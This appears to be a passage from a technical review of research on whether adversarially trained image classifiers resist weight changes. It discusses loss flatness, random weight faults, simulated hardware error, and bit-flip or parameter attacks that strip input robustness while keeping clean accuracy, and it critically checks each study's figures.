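The shared factor C gives good reason to expect some protection. If adversarial training makes the later layers magnify errors less, without proportionally reducing the margin, it limits the harm from both input and weight changes. Smaller weights in the earlier layers can help too, because they tend to produce smaller activations.

A linear classifier that withstands proportional changes to its inputs must also withstand proportional changes of the same size to its weights, and vice versa. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) starts from the identity w(x + δx) = (w + wδ)x, in which δ is a proportional change. In the four-weight example, changing each input by up to 20% lowers the score by at most 0.22, and so does changing each weight by up to 20%.

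This equivalence covers few of the weight changes possible in a deep network. Each input value feeds every unit in the first layer, so scaling that value has the same effect as scaling all the weights attached to it by the same factor. In Tsai and colleagues' MNIST network, such changes involve 784 independent choices, one for each pixel, whereas an attacker can separately change each of the first layer's 784 × 128 = 100,352 weights. The equivalence also does not cover changes to later layers.

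Research on flatness also provides experimental evidence for the objection. Plotting the loss against the weights, with the data fixed, gives a surface called the loss landscape. Changing the weights barely raises the loss in a flat region but raises it steeply in a sharp one. Flatness is therefore almost the same as weight robustness, except that it concerns loss instead of accuracy. If adversarial training led networks to flatter regions, it would probably protect their weights as well.

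Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, took small image classifiers that had completed ordinary training on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and trained them adversarially for another five or ten passes through the data. Afterwards, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights was noticeably lower. This is the strongest support for the objection because it compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones and measures the ordinary loss.

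Networks that had received only ordinary training showed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, as the number of examples used in each training step increased from 16 to 2,048, the largest curvature on the training data rose from 0.64 to 80, and accuracy on altered test images fell from 30% to 4%.

Even so, Yao, Gholami and colleagues stress that curvature in the weights has no general link to input robustness. Their counterexample is the loss (θx − y)², where the curvature in θ depends on x and the curvature in x depends on θ. The linear classifier above has the same asymmetry.

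Their comparison has two weaknesses. First, they reset the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to its initial value before the extra adversarial training. That alone could have moved the networks to a flatter region. Second, they measured curvature without scaling it to the weights. They argue that rescaling is not a concern when the architecture stays the same and only the training changes. But training can change the size of the weights, and Stutz and colleagues found that doubling or halving the weights changes the curvature about fourfold.

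### Which loss is flat?

Stutz and colleagues report the strongest correlation between flatness and input robustness. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training and added networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. For each network they measured the robust loss, which is the loss on adversarially altered images, and how much it rose when the weights changed as well:

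the average over ν of [ the maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ + ν), y) ] − the maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Here ν is a random weight change within the budget, and a lower value means a flatter robust loss. Standard adversarial training scored 1.21, and the network misclassified 62.8% of test images under attack. A variant trained with additional unlabelled images scored 0.32, with an error rate of 48.9%. Stutz and colleagues also replaced the random changes with the most harmful ones they could find, and repeated both measurements with the ordinary loss.

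| Loss whose flatness they measured | Weight changes | Correlation with robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | Random | 0.85 |
| Robust loss | Chosen to do harm | 0.54 |
| Ordinary loss | Random | 0.27 |
| Ordinary loss | Chosen to do harm | No clear relationship |

The last row is closest to an attack that alters weights to make a network fail on ordinary inputs, and in that row the relationship disappears. The correlation of 0.85 is for networks whose weights change at random while their inputs are also under attack. It suggests that the networks most robust to changed inputs also keep that robustness best under random weight changes. Because all the networks in the comparison were adversarially trained, the study cannot show whether adversarial training makes networks more robust to weight changes than ordinary training does.

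The pattern also has exceptions. Limiting the size of the weights during training reduced the error rate under attack to 56.5%, from 62.8% for standard adversarial training, but the network was still quite sensitive to chosen weight changes, with a sensitivity score of 4.57 compared with 6.48. Training with deliberately wrong labels on some pictures gave nearly the same error rate but a score of only 0.93. Chance also affects the score, since retraining the standard network changed its score from 6.49 to 5.1.

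Yamada, Kanai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021). They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The loss landscape became sharper as they allowed larger input changes during training. They also cite an earlier experiment by Prabhu and colleagues in which adversarial training produced a sharper landscape than ordinary training.

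The choice of loss matters here too. Yamada and colleagues measured each network's loss on images altered within its own training budget, so they tested the ordinary network on clean images and the one with the largest budget on images with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. Their result is consistent with the flatter ordinary loss that Yao, Gholami and colleagues found, and it does not show that adversarial training makes a network's ordinary accuracy more fragile.

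Yamada and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers, curvature grows in proportion to the size of the input change divided by the size of the weights. The proof assumes that the weights minimise the loss on every example separately. Their equation for that condition holds only if the allowed change is as large as the input itself, which would let an attacker erase the input. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about the small changes allowed in practice, and their experiments are better evidence.

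### Results that run from weights to inputs

Other research tests whether weight robustness produces input robustness. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained to keep their loss low under small, harmful weight changes. Although the training images were unaltered, robust accuracy rose from 3.4% to 25.4% and clean accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. The paper's explanation starts with a single layer that computes Wx. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the result, and changing the weights by δ adds δx, so later layers that tolerate one of these errors may also tolerate the other.

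This is evidence that the two kinds of robustness are related, but an effect of weight robustness on input robustness does not prove that input robustness affects weight robustness. The two kinds of training can have very different effects, as in Zhang, He and colleagues' mathematical model. In it, one input feature is hard to alter, while many others carry a weak signal of strength η (eta) that small changes can reverse. Adversarial training with an input budget of ε multiplies the relative weight on the hard-to-alter feature by η/(η − ε). Training against weight changes with a small budget ε multiplies it by about 1 + (2/3)ε².

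If η is 0.1 and both budgets are 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight on the reliable feature, while training against weight changes raises it by less than 0.2%. The objection is right that both move the classifier in the same direction, but nothing in the model suggests that adversarial training produces weights close to those that best withstand weight changes.

Walter and colleagues go further and derive a limit on input sensitivity from flatness in the last layer. They conclude that flatness gives robustness close to an individual input but not further away. For one example, their measure of sharpness is

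‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · [ the sum over classes j of p_j(1 − p_j) ]

where w is the list of last-layer weights, φ (phi) is the list of activations entering that layer, and p_j is the predicted probability of class j. The sum in brackets is small whenever the network is confident. With two classes it is 0.48 at 60% confidence and about 0.02 at 99%, whether or not the answer is correct. Walter and colleagues found that adversarial examples often lie in flat regions where the network is confidently wrong, so a flat loss at a given input does not show that the answer there is right.

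Opazo shows that the derivation fails even for small input changes, because it ignores the slope of the loss on individual examples. In his counterexample, three training examples have the same input, but only two have the same label. The best fit gives the majority label a probability of 2/3. The three slopes then average to zero, but none of them is zero. Changing the input by 1% raises the loss on a majority example by more than 210 times what Walter and colleagues' formula allows. Opazo's corrected bound includes the slope, so a loss that is flat in the weights does not by itself guarantee robustness to changed inputs.

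All of this evidence is limited to small weight changes, and a loss surface can be flat near the trained weights but steep further away. Curvature describes only the immediate neighbourhood. When Stutz and colleagues searched for the most harmful changes, they let each layer's weight vector move by at most 0.075% of its length. In a layer of 100,000 8-bit weights, the largest of which is four times the typical size, flipping the top bit of a single weight moves the weight vector by about 1.3% of its length, roughly 17 times their limit.

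## Experiments comparing adversarially trained and ordinary networks under weight changes

To find out how much accuracy an adversarially trained network loses when its weights change a lot, researchers have to change its weights and those of a comparison network in the same way and test both. Curvature cannot show this, and few researchers have run such experiments. Tsai and colleagues used the most harmful weight changes they could find. Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, and Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, set weights to zero at random. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) ran the largest comparison, in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, by simulating chips that do inexact arithmetic.

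| Study | Networks and data | Change | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Four dense layers, MNIST | Harmful changes to weights and inputs | Ordinary |
| Dangarikar and Merkel | Three convolutional layers, MNIST | Random weights set to zero | Ordinary |
| Duddu and colleagues | Small networks, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST | Random weights set to zero | Regularised |
| Tao and colleagues | Four ResNets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Simulated hardware error | Ordinary |

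The adversarially trained networks did worse in all four studies, but only Tsai and colleagues' experiment involved an attacker, and it used the smallest network.

### Harmful changes to a small digit classifier

Tsai and colleagues trained their MNIST network in several ways, then attacked each version's inputs and weights together for 100 steps. They set separate limits on how much each pixel value and each weight could change, and varied both limits to map each network's test accuracy.

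In this experiment, the ordinary network was vulnerable to changes in both its inputs and its weights. Adversarial training with a pixel budget of 0.09 made the network more robust to altered inputs but less robust than the ordinary one to altered weights. A third network, trained with a penalty on its sensitivity to small changes, resisted altered weights but was only slightly more robust than the ordinary one to altered inputs.

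Tsai and colleagues next combined adversarial training with a penalty on weights that, according to their bound, would let weight changes shrink the margin greatly. They scored each network by the area under its accuracy map, which measures accuracy across all combinations of limits on input and weight changes. The better of two combined networks scored about 24% higher than adversarial training alone. It also beat a network trained with penalties for both kinds of change but without adversarial images. Because the score mixes input and weight robustness, the gain does not show how much weight robustness improved. The combined networks were also trained with smaller limits on pixel changes, 0.08 and 0.03, so the penalty was not the only difference.

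The finding that adversarial training reduced weight robustness rests on contour maps of single networks, with no repeated runs. Tsai and colleagues also trained the ordinary network for 300 passes through the data with Adam, a common method for updating weights, but used other settings for the adversarially trained one. These different settings could explain some of the difference in weight robustness.

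The test also limited each weight's change to a fixed amount rather than a fraction of the weights' size. If adversarial training produced smaller weights, the network would therefore look more fragile on this test, even if it tolerated proportional changes equally well.

### Weights set to zero

Setting a weight to zero avoids the problem of scale, since the change is always as large as the weight. It also imitates a hardware defect in which a memory element gets stuck at zero. Dangarikar and Merkel tested this on an MNIST network with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and one final dense layer. They trained an ordinary version for 10 passes through the data, while the adversarially trained version had five more passes on a mixture of clean and altered images, with pixel changes of up to 0.3.

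They then set a growing share of the weights to zero, up to 80%, and averaged the results over five runs. The adversarially trained network began to lose accuracy earlier than the ordinary one, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were zero. The adversarially trained network's results were as follows, with standard deviations across the runs.

| Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, pixel changes up to 0.3 |
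|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35% ± 0.16 | 91.17% ± 0.92 |
| 40% | 70.41% ± 31.10 | 60.47% ± 29.54 |
| 80% | 11.80% ± 0.39 | 11.33% ± 0.22 |

At 80%, the network was close to guessing. The 40% row is much harder to interpret because its five runs had very different outcomes. For their accuracies to average 70.41% with a standard deviation of 31 points, at least one must be below 45%, and the other four must then average more than 75%. Dangarikar and Merkel attribute this spread to which weights happened to fail, although each run also started training from different random weights. They describe their results as directional trends, not precise measurements.

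Dangarikar and Merkel also pruned adversarially trained networks, permanently removing the smallest weights and then retraining the rest. Before any faults, the pruned and unpruned networks all had a clean accuracy of about 98.3%. At a fault rate of 40%, accuracy was 80.89% for networks with 20% of their weights pruned, 93.60% with 40% pruned, 89.10% with 60% and 72.36% with 80%. The standard deviation for the networks with 40% pruned was only 1.36 points. The figures show no clear trend, and Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning made little difference. But networks with the same kind of adversarial training and about the same clean accuracy differed by more than 20 points. This suggests that details of training matter a great deal, and that a gap between an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one may have causes other than adversarial training.

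Training length is one possible explanation for the difference, because the adversarially trained network had 15 passes and the ordinary one had 10. Stutz and colleagues found that the robust loss became much less flat once adversarial training had run long enough to overfit, and that stopping early kept it flatter. Training the ordinary network for five more ordinary passes would have made the comparison fairer.

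Duddu and colleagues report a larger gap using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that compares a network's outputs on clean and altered images. When the share of weights set to zero rose from 50% to 90%, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by 26.93% and the comparison network's by 1.14%.

Duddu and colleagues compared the adversarially trained network not with an ordinary network but with one trained using Tikhonov regularisation, a penalty that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They chose this penalty because it is mathematically equivalent to training on inputs with a little random noise, and they wanted to know whether adversarial changes act like random noise. The experiment showed that they do not. Because regularisation is a known way to make networks tolerate faults, the experiment does not show whether an ordinary network would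 have done any better than the adversarially trained one.

For ordinary networks, Duddu and colleagues estimate fault tolerance indirectly, from the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on the test data. Earlier research had linked a smaller gap to better fault tolerance.

| Data and network | Ordinary | Regularised | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 9.26% | 6.95% | 17.22% |
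| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 8.01% | 4.90% | 8.86% |
| FashionMNIST, dense | 8.60% | 3.29% | 8.83% |

Adversarial training hardly changed the gap on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, but nearly doubled it on CIFAR-10. However, adversarially trained networks are known to generalise less well than ordinary ones even when their weights are left unchanged, so the measure may reflect that weakness instead of fault tolerance.

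Both studies used random faults, which Rakin and colleagues' bit-flip results showed to be a poor guide to attacks. A network that is damaged more by thousands of random zeros is not necessarily easier to ruin with a few chosen bit flips.

### Larger networks on inexact hardware

Tao and colleagues tested larger networks on harder data. They were interested in experimental chips that store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory element. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to a grid of these elements, and the resulting currents add up, so it carries out a layer's multiplications and additions in one step. This saves energy, but resistance in the wires and other imperfections distort the sums.

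In software, they simulated grids of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 elements, with average errors of 14% and 26% in the sums. They ran two ten-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and two twenty-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures in 100 classes. Each network had an ordinary version and four adversarially trained versions, with pixel budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255.

On the smaller grid, clean accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points for the ordinary networks and 6.2 for the adversarially trained ones. On the larger grid, it fell by 6.4 and 10.3 points. Tao and colleagues say the adversarially trained networks lost twice as much, although their averages give ratios of 1.8 and 1.6. The largest loss was 20.12 points, in a CIFAR-100 network with a training budget of 4/255. No ordinary network lost more than 9.83 points.

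The next table gives clean accuracy for the narrower network on each dataset.

| Data | Training | Exact arithmetic | 32 × 32 grid | 64 × 64 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 89.85% | 88.26% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 2/255 | 84.55% | 80.45% | 75.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 6/255 | 75.22% | 70.91% | 69.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.44% | 62.47% | 57.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, 2/255 | 59.81% | 52.72% | 45.55% |
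| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, 6/255 | 49.00% | 39.25% | 33.33% |

The damage did not always grow with the training budget. On CIFAR-10 with the larger grid, the network trained with a budget of 2/255 lost 8.57 points, while the one trained with 6/255 lost 5.95. Every adversarially trained network in the table still lost more than its ordinary counterpart.

This is better evidence than the MNIST experiments, because the pattern held for all four architectures and on both grids. But it resembles an attack on stored weights less closely than they do. The error in each sum depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so it only roughly corresponds to a change of weights, and no attacker chose it to do harm. The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate to begin with, and they probably had more correct answers with small margins, which almost any disturbance could overturn.

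### Possible reasons for the greater fragility

Dangarikar and Merkel offer a hypothesis based on decision boundaries, which separate the inputs that a network puts in one class from those it puts in another. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training examples, so that a small change to an image does not cross it. They suggest that zeroing weights distorts the boundary and pushes it back towards the examples, so small input changes become harmful again. They say their results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it.

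The hypothesis explains a loss of input robustness better than the early loss of clean accuracy, because a boundary that starts further from the examples should have more room to move before it reaches them. If the hypothesis is right, robust accuracy should also fall well before clean accuracy, but as faults rose from 0% to 40%, robust accuracy fell 31 points and clean accuracy fell 28. Measuring how far the boundary moves as weights fail would test the hypothesis directly, but Dangarikar and Merkel did not do this.

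Tao and colleagues looked inside the networks instead. They compared each layer's output on the simulated chip with its output under exact arithmetic, using 1,000 images from each dataset. In the later layers, the error was larger relative to the signal in the adversarially trained networks. To find out why, they measured the "layer cushion", the largest μ for which

μ · ‖A‖ · ‖z‖ ≤ ‖Az‖

holds for every sample image. Here A is the layer's weights, z is the signal entering the layer, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Random noise spreads in all directions, and ‖A‖ determines how much the layer magnifies it on average. The right-hand side is the size of the signal that leaves the layer. A small μ therefore means that the layer magnifies noise much more than it magnifies the signal. For the worst image, the noise's share of the squared output grows by a factor of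 1/μ², so halving μ quadruples it.

In the CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training lowered μ in most of the later layers. It also made the ReLU units shrink their inputs less, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that they filter out less noise. A related measure for the last two convolutional layers of a CIFAR-100 network fell only from 0.1325 to 0.1304, a drop too small to explain much.

These measurements suggest that adversarial training makes later layers magnify errors more relative to the signal, whereas magnifying them less could in principle have protected the weights. The measurements come from exact arithmetic, so they reflect the trained weights rather than a peculiarity of the simulated chip.

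Duddu and colleagues propose that adversarially trained networks depend too heavily on a few large weights, and that the other weights cannot compensate if these are lost. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.125 in the adversarially trained network and 0.032 in the regularised one. On FashionMNIST, the figures were 0.179 and 0.024. Regularisation tends to keep weights small, so it may account for much of the difference. Rescaling layers can also widen the spread without changing how a network responds when some of its weights become zero.

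Tao and colleagues also connect their result to the loss landscape, suggesting that adversarial training ends in sharp regions where any disturbance raises the loss substantially. Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, had expected adversarial training to produce flatter landscapes. They found no such flattening when they plotted the loss around trained networks, scaling each random weight change to the size of the weights it altered. Yamada and colleagues attribute the sharpness to the deliberate choice of input changes. In their linear classifier, training on adversarial changes made the landscape much sharper than training on random noise within the same limit.

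Yao, Gholami and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had a flatter ordinary loss, which counts against an explanation based on sharpness. But their finding may be compatible with Tao and colleagues' results, because curvature describes the effect of very small weight changes, while the simulated chips made errors of 14% or more.

### Results in the other direction

No published side-by-side test appears to show an adversarially trained network keeping its clean accuracy better than an ordinary one when their weights are changed. Because so few tests exist, this is only weak evidence that adversarial training doesn't help. None of the four studies tried flipping a small number of chosen bits, the kind of attack that has done the most damage to ordinary networks.

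Some indirect results are more favourable to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Duddu and colleagues varied the pixel budget and found a gap between training and test accuracy of 17.22% at 8/255, 10.97% at 4/255 and 8.19% at 2/255, compared with 9.26% for the ordinary network. They treat a smaller gap as a sign of greater fault tolerance. By this measure, the network trained at 2/255 was slightly more tolerant of faults than the ordinary one, and those trained at the two larger budgets were less tolerant. They did not report a fault test at 2/255 that could confirm this.

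Tao and colleagues found that hardware errors sometimes raised robust accuracy. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained against pixel changes of up to 2/255, using changes of up to 8/255. It classified 16.2% of the images correctly with exact arithmetic and 27.79% on the larger simulated grid. When the attack was also limited to 2/255, the grid lowered robust accuracy from 69.42% to 66.26%.

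The improvement does not show that the weights are robust, because the attacker knew all the weights but not the hardware and so prepared images to fool a network slightly different from the one in use. Ordinary networks benefited even more from this mismatch. Under an attack that only observes a network's outputs, again with image changes of up to 8/255, the larger grid raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 0.32% to 49.35%, but the adversarially trained network's only from 57.14% to 63.75%. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary networks in which most of this benefit disappeared once the attacker had access to the chip.

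## Weight changes that remove input robustness and leave accuracy intact

An attacker who changes the weights of an adversarially trained network may want to remove only its robustness to small input changes. If the attack succeeds, the network with the new weights θ′ still classifies ordinary inputs correctly, so a test of accuracy on those inputs can miss the attack.

The new weights cause few errors until somebody submits altered inputs. Because the network has lost its input robustness, ordinary adversarial examples work against it, whereas a backdoor responds only to its maker's trigger. Anyone who can run a standard input-level attack can therefore exploit the network, even without knowing that its weights have changed.

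### Why accuracy does not determine robustness

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs that are equal in every ordinary example, as neighbouring pixels in a smooth picture nearly are. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and answers A if the sum is positive. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the input (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.6. With weights of 5.5 and −4.5, it scores 3.3 − 2.7, which is also 0.6. Only the sum of the two weights matters when the inputs are equal, so both classifiers give the same score on every ordinary input.

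An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can lower the first score by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1, to 0.5, so the answer stays the same. The same attacker can lower the second score by 0.1 × (5.5 + 4.5) = 1, to −0.4, which changes the answer.

The weights in this example change a lot, but small changes are enough when there are many inputs. If 3,072 weights each change by 0.01, so that their effects cancel out on ordinary pictures, then shifting every pixel value by 8/255 can move the score by an extra 0.96. Goodfellow and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples.

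### Flipped bits in four protected networks

In *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) tested whether flipping a few bits could remove input robustness and leave accuracy intact. They trained four small image classifiers with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that compares outputs on clean and altered images, and stored the weights as 8-bit numbers. Their simulated attacker looked for flips that lowered a robustness score while keeping the drop in accuracy on clean images below a set limit.

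| Network and data | Flipped bits | Clean accuracy before and after | Score without protection | Score with TRADES | Score after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3, MNIST | 30 | 99.12%, 98.44% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 |
| FCN-2, MNIST | 49 | 89.35%, 88.95% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 71 | 79.83%, 78.90% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 101 | 72.63%, 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 |

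Every network lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy, while its robustness score fell by between 59.9% and 72.9%. The bit flips removed between 81% and 89% of the robustness that TRADES had added, leaving the scores slightly above those of the unprotected networks. In LeNet-3, which has 61,706 weights stored in about 494,000 bits, 30 flips changed roughly one bit in 16,000.

The attack needs more access than an ordinary input-level or bit-flip attack. Ghavami and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the hardware, can flip exactly the chosen bits, and can also alter the images the network receives. They did not test the attack on physical memory, where unplanned flips could reduce clean accuracy and so reveal it.

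### What the robustness score measures

For each image, Ghavami and colleagues divide the gap between the two highest class probabilities by the length of the input (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), then average the results to get the score. They reason that an image with a larger gap lies further from the point where the network's answer changes. The score is not the same as robust accuracy. They report it for images altered with DeepFool, an input-level attack that looks for the smallest change needed to alter a network's answer.

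A smaller gap does not always mean less robustness, however. Suppose a two-class network's scores for an input differ by 2. The usual conversion to probabilities gives 0.88 and 0.12, a gap of 0.76. Halving all the weights in the last layer reduces the score difference to 1 and the gap to 0.46. The robustness score drops by 39%, although the network still gives the same answer to every input and so has the same robust accuracy. The robustness score also ignores whether the class with the highest probability is the correct one.

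The reported scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. A digit with 100 white pixels of value 1 has a length of 10, so its score could not exceed 0.1, yet the table lists scores up to 0.716. Ghavami and colleagues must have scaled the inputs differently or computed something else, so comparisons between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

They also give more direct evidence, showing altered digits that the protected LeNet-3 classified correctly before the flips and incorrectly afterwards. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed visibly smaller changes to the images to fool LeNet-5 once its weights had changed. These examples make a loss of robustness likely, but without robust accuracy figures they do not show how many images it affected.

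### Adversarial parameters

Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, did measure robust accuracy, and they gave the goal of such an attack a definition. A set of weights θ′ is a set of "adversarial parameters" for a trained network with weights θ if it meets three conditions:

- θ′ differs from θ by only a small amount, such as a fixed maximum change per weight.
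- The network has almost the same clean accuracy with θ′ as with θ.
- The network is much less robust to altered inputs with θ′ than with θ.

To compare attacks, they combine the last two conditions in one number, the adversarial rate:

adversarial rate = γ₁ · (1 − γ₂)

Here γ₁ is the share of clean accuracy that the network keeps after the attack, and γ₂ is the share of robustness it keeps. Both are capped at 1. A perfect attack keeps all the accuracy and none of the robustness, so its rate is 1. In one experiment, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 77% and robust accuracy from 45% to 8%, so γ₁ = 77/80 = 0.96, γ₂ = 8/45 = 0.18, and the rate was 0.96 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.79.

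The rate alone does not show how much clean accuracy a network has lost. Random changes that cut a network's clean accuracy from 80% to 57% and its robust accuracy from 45% to 19% still had a rate of 0.41. Yu and colleagues therefore count an attack as a failure if the network keeps less than 90% of its original clean accuracy. This limit is generous, since it lets a network that starts at 80% fall to 72%, a drop that an owner who checks accuracy would notice.

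### Results for VGG19 and ResNet56

Yu and colleagues adversarially trained two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet56, before changing their weights. In the main experiment, the attacker could change each weight by at most a fixed percentage of its size, and also altered the layers that rescale activations. The attacker had access to 500 correctly classified images. The table gives robust accuracy for pixel changes of up to 8/255.

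| Largest change per weight | VGG19, clean | VGG19, robust | ResNet56, clean | ResNet56, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% | 83% | 49% |
| 2% | 78% | 38% | 84% | 39% |
| 4% | 77% | 30% | 85% | 27% |
| 6% | 76% | 22% | 86% | 14% |
| 8% | 76% | 10% | 87% | 6% |
| 10% | 77% | 8% | 87% | 1% |
| 10%, random | 78% | 34% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Changing each weight by up to 10% removed nearly all of ResNet56's robust accuracy and raised its clean accuracy by four points. The rise makes sense because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and removing the protection can recover part of that loss. An operator who watches only for drops in accuracy would think the network had improved.

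Random changes of the same size reduced robust accuracy much less. Stutz and colleagues found a similar contrast in the loss on altered images. The loss rose quickly when they moved each layer's weight vector by 0.5% of its length in a harmful direction, while their tests with random directions used changes of up to 50%.

Yet Yu and colleagues describe VGG19 as approximately safe when each weight can change by at most 2%. The two findings are compatible because the attacks had different requirements. Stutz and colleagues searched for a separate harmful change for each batch of images and did not have to preserve clean accuracy. Yu and colleagues needed one set of weights that kept clean accuracy and removed robustness across the whole dataset.

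Changing the weights by at most 2% was enough when the attack targeted a single image. The experiment used 100 images that VGG19 classified correctly and for which a standard attack had found no adversarial example. For every image, it found a separate set of weights within that limit with which the network still classified the image correctly but could no longer resist small changes to it.

A second series of experiments exchanged pairs of weights within a layer, about 1% of the pairs in each chosen layer, which changed only the positions of the stored values. With exchanges in 20 layers of ResNet56, clean accuracy fell from 83% to 78% and robust accuracy from 49% to 18%. With exchanges in 30 layers, they fell to 72% and 9%. Yu and colleagues list the 30-layer result with a rate of 0.71, but the attack failed by their own rule because 72% is less than nine tenths of 83%.

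In VGG19, random exchanges removed slightly more robust accuracy than chosen ones, but they also lowered clean accuracy to between 57% and 67%, while chosen exchanges kept it between 72% and 76%. Random damage tends to reduce both kinds of accuracy, as it did when Dangarikar and Merkel set weights to zero. Choosing the exchanges helps the attacker here by preserving clean accuracy.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

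Yu and colleagues measured robust accuracy with one attack, the same step-by-step search that adversarial training uses. A stronger attack might have lowered the figures of 45% and 49% from before the weight changes. It could not have raised the 1% measured afterwards, because each successful attack proves that the network fails on that input. The weight changes therefore left ResNet56 with almost no robustness.

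They also estimated how far each image was from a wrong answer by dividing its margin by the rate at which the margin changes as the pixels change, but this estimate is less reliable. For VGG19 it averaged 0.077, or about 20 brightness levels per pixel value, although changes of eight levels were enough to cause wrong answers on more than half the test images. ResNet56 had an estimate of only 0.0194 but a higher robust accuracy than VGG19. When the attacker exchanged weights in 20 of ResNet56's layers, the estimate fell only to 0.0187, while robust accuracy fell by 31 points. This is another reason to be cautious about Ghavami and colleagues' score, which also depends on a gap between classes instead of a count of wrong answers.

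Both studies used networks that were modest even at the time. RobustBench lists a 2023 network with 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with a stricter set of attacks. A later version of the work, Yu, Wang and Gao (2023), tests networks from various robust training methods against various input-level attacks, and robustness still fell significantly. This partly answers the objection, but neither version shows how the best current networks would respond.

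A limit of 10% per weight still lets the attacker change nearly every weight. A handful of bit flips cannot do that, so the attacker would have to rewrite the model file. Someone who can do that could also substitute an ordinary network with high clean accuracy and no input robustness. Keeping the changes small helps the attacker only if the owner inspects the weights loosely, because an exact comparison with a trusted copy would reveal either the small changes or the substitution. Ghavami and colleagues' attack, which flips at most 101 bits, is closer to what an attacker could do through memory errors.

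### What the existence theorems prove

Yu and colleagues also prove that adversarial parameters exist for certain networks. Their first two theorems concern fully connected networks with one hidden layer. If the hidden layer is wide enough, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can create an adversarial example arbitrarily close to a correctly classified image while the network still classifies the image itself correctly. For a set of images, there are weights that keep clean accuracy at least as high as before and give at least half the images an adversarial example.

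The theorem for a whole set of images makes four assumptions:

- The gap between any two class scores stays below some limit A near the ordinary images.
- For every hidden unit, the weights leading to any two classes differ by more than some amount c.
- On every image, at least a share η of the hidden units are clearly active.
- The ordinary images have a dimension lower than the number of inputs minus the number of classes, which leaves directions in which they never vary.

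The last condition plays the same role as the equal inputs in the two-weight example. Weights can change along the unused directions without affecting the network's output on any ordinary image, but an attacker can still move an image in those directions.

Yu and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for most networks and say that MNIST and CIFAR-10 clearly satisfy the condition on dimension. That is plausible for MNIST, where many edge pixels are black in nearly every image, but less clear for CIFAR-10. The proof needs directions at right angles to every ordinary image, so the images must lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. Images that vary in only a few ways may not lie in one, just as a coiled wire is one-dimensional but does not fit in a plane. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images with 3,072 values each, so they could easily extend in every direction, if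 only slightly in some.

The required width is also far beyond real networks. When the weight changes are small, the theorem for a whole set of images needs more than

2 · A · m / (ε · γ · c · η)

hidden units, where m is the number of classes, ε the largest change per pixel value and γ the largest change per weight. As an illustration, take ten classes, A = 10, ε = 8/255, γ = 0.01, c = 0.01 and η = 0.5. The formula then asks for about 130 million hidden units. Nor does widening a network necessarily help. If the weights behave like random numbers, as Yu and colleagues suppose, the smallest difference c shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of units grows, which cancels the gain.

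Even where the theorem applies, it sometimes guarantees only what was already true. It guarantees that at least half the images have an adversarial example, but VGG19, with a robust accuracy of 45%, already met that threshold before its weights were changed.

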